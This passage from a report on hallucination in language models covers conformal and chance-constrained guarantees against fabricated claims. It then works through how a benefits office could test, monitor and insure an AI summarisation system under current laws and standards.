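Methods based on a model's internal activity detected persistent errors better than methods based on the wording of its answer. Comparing answers worked best for correcting errors that rephrasing could fix. A developer could combine answer comparison with a method based on internal activity, but if both miss the same confident errors, the second detector adds only false alarms.

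### Abstaining with a statistical guarantee

A detector gives a score, and someone still has to decide what score is too high. The simplest rule is to withhold any answer below a confidence threshold, as a model should when wrong answers are penalized. But a threshold does not by itself limit the error rate. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that hallucinates 10% of the time and is equally confident in all its answers. Any threshold would either accept every answer, leaving the error rate at 10%, or reject every answer.

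Conformal methods choose the threshold from past cases in a way that does give a guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto adapted them to language models in 2024, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the approach on models that work from reference texts. Suppose a hospital wants at least 90% of its discharge letters to contain no false statements:

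1. Experts mark every claim in 99 AI-written letters as true or false. These letters are the calibration set.
2. Software scores each claim by how well the patient's records support it.
3. For each letter, the hospital finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim.
4. It sorts the 99 cut-offs and takes the 90th lowest.
5. In each new letter, software deletes every claim that does not score above that cut-off.

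The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. A new letter also has some lowest cut-off that would remove all its false claims, though nobody knows what it is. If the new letter comes from the same process as the other 99, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. There is then at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the one the hospital chose, in which case every remaining claim is true. With *n* calibration letters and a permitted failure rate α, the hospital takes the cut-off in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is:

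P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

This guarantee requires the experts' marks to be right and the calibration letters and the new letter to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. It holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or the scores are bad, because bad scores only make the software delete more. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so a hospital with an unlucky set of 99 letters could end up with 85%.

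The guarantee also permits useless output. If the software deletes every claim, the empty letter contains nothing false and counts as a success. Chen and colleagues found that high targets often produced empty or uninformative answers. Filtering cannot add a missing fact, and it may delete a true one. A letter that omits the patient's penicillin allergy still satisfies the guarantee, so a hospital has to measure omissions separately.

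Their most encouraging finding was that small models that only check whether a text supports a claim did as well as large language models at scoring, or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation. An organisation could therefore score every claim in every document.

### Why an average guarantee does not cover one person

The 90% applies to all letters taken together. Suppose a hospital with a 95% target produces 900 letters for ordinary patients and 100 for patients with complicated histories. If 873 of the first group and 77 of the second contain no false statements, the hospital meets its target, with 950 out of 1,000. But a patient with a complicated history has a 23% chance of getting a letter with a false statement, compared with 3% for an ordinary patient.

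Ye, Pan and Li (2026) measured gaps like this in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*. They studied the weaker guarantee that a set of candidate answers contains at least one correct answer. The standard method used one threshold for all questions.

| Questions | Target | Average, standard method | Worst group, standard method | Worst group, adjusted method |
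|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 95% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 88.8% |
| Trivia | 70% | 69.5% | 49.3% | 69.2% |

The adjusted method varies its threshold with signs of each question's difficulty. It nearly closed the gap for trivia but not for mathematics. The sets of answers were also large. In mathematics, the standard method kept an average of 4.7 of the five candidate answers, so the user still had to work out which one was right.

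An organisation can ask for a guarantee for each group it cares about, such as patients who need an interpreter or job applicants with foreign qualifications, but it needs marked examples from each group. It cannot get such a guarantee for each individual, because mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee the same reliability for every possible case from a finite sample without further assumptions. A patient who belongs to several unusual groups may resemble nobody in the calibration set.

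### When the cases change

The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the calibration set. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from other models, the share of fully accurate outputs could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. A hospital takes the same risk if it keeps the old threshold after updating its language model, changing its prompt or opening a new clinic.

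The researchers also replaced some of the true claims in the test outputs with plausible false ones. As the share of false claims rose, accuracy dropped sharply below the target. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration set restored accuracy, but left many more outputs empty. In practice, nobody knows how many plausible false claims future cases will contain.

The software gives no signal when this happens. It keeps deleting claims below the old cut-off, and the remaining text looks as clean as before. An organisation finds out only if people keep marking a sample of new outputs.

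### A guarantee for a single prompt

Mohandas's method, chance-constrained inference, seems to avoid the problem of averages because it deals with one prompt at a time. The model writes a series of drafts in reply to the same prompt, and an automatic verifier marks each one as valid or invalid. After each draft, software calculates the share of invalid drafts so far and a margin for chance:

margin = √(ln(2 log₂(2*n*)/δ) / (2*n*))

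Here *n* is the number of drafts and δ is the permitted chance of a wrong verdict, such as 5%. The system returns the next draft if the share plus the margin is within the chosen risk limit. It abstains if the share minus the margin is above the limit or if it reaches its maximum number of drafts.

With δ at 5%, users can be 95% confident that the system's verdict on the prompt is right. When the system accepts a prompt, the guarantee covers all the drafts the model might write in reply to it, but does not extend to other patients. It assumes that the drafts are independent and that the verifier is correct, and the second assumption is hard to meet. If speech-recognition software turns "ibuprofen" into "nifedipine" in a transcript, every draft may contain the wrong drug. A verifier that uses the same transcript will pass them all, so the method will certify the error.

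Certifying a small risk also takes a very large number of drafts. At a limit of 1%, the formula requires about 32,000 drafts in a row with no invalid ones, for each prompt. Mohandas tested the method only at a limit of 40%, which takes 17 such drafts. At that setting it accepted easy factual questions and rejected hard ones, such as questions about future events. No hospital could accept a 40% chance of a false statement in a prescription, so the method is not yet practical for limiting error in high-stakes work.

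### Which claims software can check

Software can check a claim almost completely when a full record exists and the comparison requires no judgement. It can check whether a quotation appears word for word in a supplied text, whether a column of figures adds up, or whether a registration number is in a public register. According to a Canadian ruling mentioned by Liu and colleagues, checking whether cited cases exist takes only "a simple search on CanLII", a free database with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. The United States has no equivalent, so the same check there may require a paid subscription.

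Most claims in a real document fall short of this standard in some way.

| Claim | Available record | What software can establish |
|---|---|---|
| "The court decided this in 2019" | Complete database of rulings | That the case exists and its date; less reliably, that it supports the argument |
| "She said she had never managed staff" | Recording of the interview | Whether she said it, if the recording is clear |
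| "He takes 5 mg a day" | Prescription record | What a doctor prescribed, but not what he takes |
| "The rash was red and raised" | Sound recording only | Whether someone described it that way, but not how it looked |
| "The applicant's account seemed evasive" | Transcript | What the applicant said, but not whether the judgement is fair |
| "He reported no chest pain" | None, because nobody recorded the visit | Nothing |

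For the last kind of claim, comparing drafts or reading hidden states can show that the model was uncertain, but not what the patient said. An organisation can start keeping a record, with the patient's consent, or stop the model from writing such claims. For example, if the software leaves the examination section of a telephone consultation note blank for the doctor to fill in, the model cannot invent an examination there.

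## What evidence should an organisation have before relying on these outputs?

Error rates depend on the model, the task, the documents and the reviewer, so an organisation needs evidence about its intended use. Engineers organise such evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for one stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write a version called a safety case. They start with a main claim, break it into smaller claims and support each with evidence that a critic can inspect. Under the third premise, a dependable limit on error is acceptable in place of an explanation, and an assurance case for a language model can supply that limit.

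### A claim that a test could refute

Imagine a benefits office that decides 200,000 disability claims a year. It wants a language model to condense each application form, set of medical letters and interview transcript into two pages, from which an official will decide the claim. "The summaries are accurate" is too vague to test. A better claim would be:

*For first applications in English, with up to 60 typed pages of documents, fewer than 1 summary in 1,000 contains a fabrication that could change the award.*

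The full version specifies the model version, the prompt and any software checks, and it applies to the summary as the official receives it. It does not cover handwritten documents, interviews through an interpreter or appeals, so officials keep summarising those themselves until the office has evidence about them too.

Some fabrications matter more than others, so the office sets a limit for each level of severity:

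| Severity | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Could change the award | "She works 20 hours a week", when no document mentions a job | 1 summary in 1,000 |
| Needs correcting but could not change the award | An invented date for a routine appointment | 1 in 100 |
| Trivial | An unsigned letter credited to "Dr Lewis" | 1 in 20 |

Omissions have the same limits but a separate count.

A limit of 1 in 1,000 could still leave almost 200 people a year with a fabrication that might cost them money. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long a wrongly refused person goes without income and how often the office corrects its mistakes. Statistics cannot settle that question, so the officials who answer for the decisions should set the limits, after consulting claimants' representatives. They should do this before the test, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose whatever rate the system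 achieved.

### How many cases to check

If the true rate of serious fabrications is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen summaries contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the office needs enough clean summaries to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, *n* is 2,995. A handy approximation is 3/*p*. The number rises if reviewers find any failures (figures rounded up):

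| Limit to establish | No failures found | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 cases | 95 | 125 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

The office has to choose one column in advance. Suppose it checks 3,000 summaries, finds one failure and then decides to check another 1,750, hoping to find no more. If the office allows itself this second round, a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% overall chance of passing, not 5%.

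A test that allows no fabrications often rejects good systems. A system that fabricates in 1 summary in 10,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 26% chance of failing a test of 3,000 summaries. If the office instead checks 6,300 summaries and allows up to two with fabrications, that system has a 97% chance of passing. At half an hour per summary, the larger test takes 3,150 hours of reviewing instead of 1,500.

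Software companies sometimes work with far smaller samples. In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a system of layered checks sold by their employer, FlowX.AI. In their example, an imaginary insurer tests a software fix on 50 cases. Even a perfect score would only rule out error rates above 5.8%.

The 3,000 summaries must come from 3,000 separate claims, drawn at random from the kinds of claim that the office will handle. Checking 3,000 sentences from 100 summaries does not count, because errors in the same summary often share a cause. An overall result may also be a poor guide to a small group. If 150 of the claimants have a rare illness and reviewers find no failures in their summaries, the failure rate for that group could still be as high as 2%. The office can check more of those claims or exclude them from the scope.

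### Fixing the standard of review

The office also needs written rules on what counts as an error. If a claimant says she rests halfway up the stairs and the summary says she "cannot manage stairs", reviewers may disagree about whether that is a fabrication or a fair paraphrase. Reviews of AI-written medical notes showed that how such cases are classified can greatly change the error rate. If the office sets the rules after seeing the results, it can choose ones that give almost any rate it likes, so it should publish the rules, with examples, before the test begins.

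Two reviewers who do not work for the supplier should judge each summary separately, with a third to settle disagreements. They will still miss some errors, and the office can estimate how many by planting known fabrications among the test summaries. If reviewers catch 80% of them, 3,000 apparently clean summaries only support a limit of 1.25 in 1,000, and the office needs about 3,750 to support 1 in 1,000. Planted errors have to resemble real ones, because reviewers will easily catch absurd ones.

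### Comparing the system with officials

Officials' summaries contain errors too. If 4 in 1,000 of them include a serious false statement, a system held below 1 in 1,000 would spare at least 600 claimants a year from such an error. If the officials' rate is only 1 in 5,000, the same system could make more of these errors than they do and still meet its limit.

To find out, reviewers should apply the same rules to both kinds of summary without knowing who or what wrote them. If the true rates were 4 and 1 in 1,000, the office would need about 4,300 summaries of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It should also compare the decisions that officials reach with each kind of summary, because a fluent summary may discourage them from opening the documents.

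### Checks in daily use

A good test result does not justify removing every other check. The software could link each statement to its supporting page, and the office could require officials to open that page before using the statement to refuse or reduce an award. Officials would then rely on the summary only for less important facts. Software could also delete poorly supported statements, with a statistical guarantee that holds as long as new claims resemble the old ones.

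Neither check reveals an illness missing from the summary. The claimant might notice the omission, so the office could send them the summary before deciding. Claimants know whether they have a job and which conditions they reported, but some will be too ill to read two pages carefully or too worried to object.

Combining checks helps less if they share a weakness. Răduță and colleagues multiply the shares of errors that each layer misses to get the share that escapes their whole system. This is correct only if the layers fail independently.

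### Monitoring and a rule for stopping

After launch, the office should keep doing the full review on a random sample of summaries. Reviewing 60 a week would take roughly one full-time reviewer. If the rate of serious fabrications jumped to 1 in 100, the reviewer would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within five weeks. By then the office would have decided about 19,000 claims, around 190 of them with a serious fabrication in the summary. If the rate only doubled, from 1 to 2 in 1,000, reaching the same chance of finding at least one would take about 25 weeks, and finding one would not prove that the rate had changed.

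*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), by researchers at the Canadian bank CIBC, separates measures that need a known right answer from those that do not. The first kind usually works only after the fact. The office can track the second kind every day, for example by counting statements that software cannot match to a document. A sudden rise in that count would be a reason to review more summaries, although it would not show how many contain fabrications.

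The office should also decide in advance when to stop using the system. It could suspend the system if reviewers find three serious fabrications in any block of 1,000 audited summaries. If the system's true rate were exactly at the limit of one per 1,000, each block would have an 8% chance of triggering a suspension. At five times the limit, the chance would be about 88%. A block takes about 17 weeks, so the office also needs faster triggers, such as a summary that mixes two claimants' files or a model change the supplier did not announce. Someone outside the project should have the power to suspend the system, and enough officials must still know how to write summaries without it.

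Such a rule is easy to bend. Răduță and colleagues describe an imaginary insurer that aims for 90% correctness. Its system scores 72% at first and 88% after a repair. The insurer then starts to introduce the repaired version, although it still misses the 90% target.

### When the system or the claimants change

The 3,000 clean summaries are evidence about the system that produced them. A new model version may remove one kind of error and introduce another. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, guessed more often than its predecessor. A small change to the prompt, such as asking for shorter summaries, could also turn "no job since 2021" into "no job". The office's contract should therefore fix the model version and require notice before the supplier withdraws it.

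Re-running the old test documents through a new version takes little effort, but reviewers have to check the new summaries. If staff keep adjusting the prompt until those documents produce no errors, the prompt may work only on those documents, so the final check needs claims they haven't used in testing. Răduță and colleagues suggest giving a new version a small share of live work, perhaps 10%, and reversing the change automatically if results get worse. For benefit claims, it would be safer to withhold the new version's summaries from officials until reviewers have checked them.

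Even if the software stays the same, a change in the applications or the rules can weaken the evidence for relying on it, because the old test no longer represents the work. For example, the office may start to accept applications from a region where doctors write longer letters, or Parliament may change the rules so that a previously unimportant fact decides the award.

### A remedy for people harmed

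At a rate just below the limit, the office should expect more than a hundred serious fabrications a year, so it needs a way to correct them. Every claimant should receive the summary with the decision, and an official who had no part in the decision should reconsider disputed claims using the original documents. If the summary was wrong, the office should pay what it owes from the original date and compensate the claimant for losses such as a missed rent payment.

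The fault behind one confirmed fabrication may also have affected people who never complained. The office should keep every summary with the model version and prompt that produced it, so that it can find other summaries with the same fault and write to the claimants affected.

### What laws and standards require

None of the main laws and standards examined here sets a maximum rate of fabrication. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring suppliers to measure it. Its accuracy rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their life. The instructions for use must declare that level and how the supplier measured it. The rule gives no number and does not mention fabrication, so a supplier could declare how often its system copies dates correctly without counting the statements it invents.

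These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, so a supplier might argue that a summary only prepares for that evaluation. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission interprets the exemptions narrowly in its draft guidelines of May 2026, and does not extend them to a tool that belongs to a larger AI system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about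 a person. A tool whose summaries feed an automatic eligibility score would probably not be exempt.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a system that meets them is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management. The standard on accuracy and robustness, which Spain's AI regulator AESIA identifies as prEN 18229-2, was still in development.

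American and British policy and the main international frameworks mostly ask for a process:

| Document | What it asks for | Does it require a measured fabrication rate? |
|---|---|---|
| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and offer a remedy or appeal | No, the agency chooses what to measure |
| UK roadmap for third-party AI assurance (2025) | Government support for a voluntary market in independent assessment | No |
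| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central departments publish descriptions of tools that significantly influence decisions | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | An organisation runs a management system for AI, which auditors can certify | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) and its generative AI profile (2024) | Voluntary guidance on measuring and managing risks, including "confabulation" | No, but it recommends measuring such risks |

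The American memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to adopt its minimum practices. It defines AI as high-impact when an output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, so an agency might argue that a summary does not qualify. It does not bind the states, which run many benefit programmes. Sector-specific rules may require more, as medical-device law does for some AI scribes.

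An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found a system for managing AI risks in place. The benefits office could have this certificate and still not know how often its summaries include a made-up job.

### Liability and insurance

Fear of paying compensation could lead organisations to collect better evidence than the law requires. A company may be liable for its chatbot's false statements, as Air Canada was in *Moffatt*, but its supplier may bear little of the cost. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites OpenAI's standard business terms, which cap the supplier's liability at 12 months of the customer's fees. If the benefits office paid £100,000 a year under such terms and a faulty model led to £1 million in compensation, the office would bear at least £900,000.

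European law leaves a similar gap. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The EU's revised product liability law covers software, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a wrongly refused benefit would not normally qualify.

Insurers are limiting what they cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. If a model invents a drug allergy and a patient is injured because the doctor doesn't question it, the hospital and its insurer could dispute whether the injury arose out of the AI or the doctor's mistake.

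By mid-2026, state filings contained 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show how many customers have it. The exclusions also apply to general liability policies. Bad advice and lost income more often fall under professional liability cover, and national governments usually bear their own losses, so the exclusions would put little pressure on a state benefits office.

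Some specialist insurers require evidence of performance. Under Munich Re's aiSure, available since 2018, the insurer and the customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate for one use, and the policy pays if the system falls short. The agreed target resembles the main claim of an assurance case. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover for failures including hallucinations, and draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems when it decides what to insure.

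*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI threats. It found that some insurers specialise in declining performance and others in hallucination. However, the study relied mainly on public descriptions, and an insurer that advertises cover for hallucinations might still reject a particular claim. A policy that pays the benefits office when accuracy falls does not help a person claiming benefits unless the office passes the money on.

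### Paperwork and delay

Critics object that certification can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the dangers. Insurance can fail in a similar way. CSIS describes research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, but set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently.

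An organisation should require evidence that could have counted against the system, such as the results of a test on 3,000 summaries, rather than a policy document. If the organisation publishes its error limits before the test and the failures afterwards, and lets claimants' groups inspect a sample with personal details removed, outsiders can check more than whether the forms are complete. Someone must still have the time to examine the evidence and the power to suspend the system.

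However, strict demands may keep useful tools from people who need them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the recent delay to its rules only bought time. If officials make four serious errors per 1,000 summaries and the tool makes one, waiting six months to adopt the tool means about 300 more claimants with such an error.

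But the office cannot know that the tool is better until it has made the comparison, and a large organisation can soon recover the time this takes. If the tool saves 20 minutes per claim, it makes up for 1,500 hours of reviewing after 4,500 claims, which a large organisation handles in little more than a week. An office with 1,000 claims a year would need four and a half years. Small offices could share one large test if they use the same model, prompt and kinds of document, and then each check 300 local cases. If none failed, that would rule out a local failure rate above 1 in 100. An office that cannot manage even this could still use the tool to find passages in a file, provided that officials read the passages themselves before deciding.
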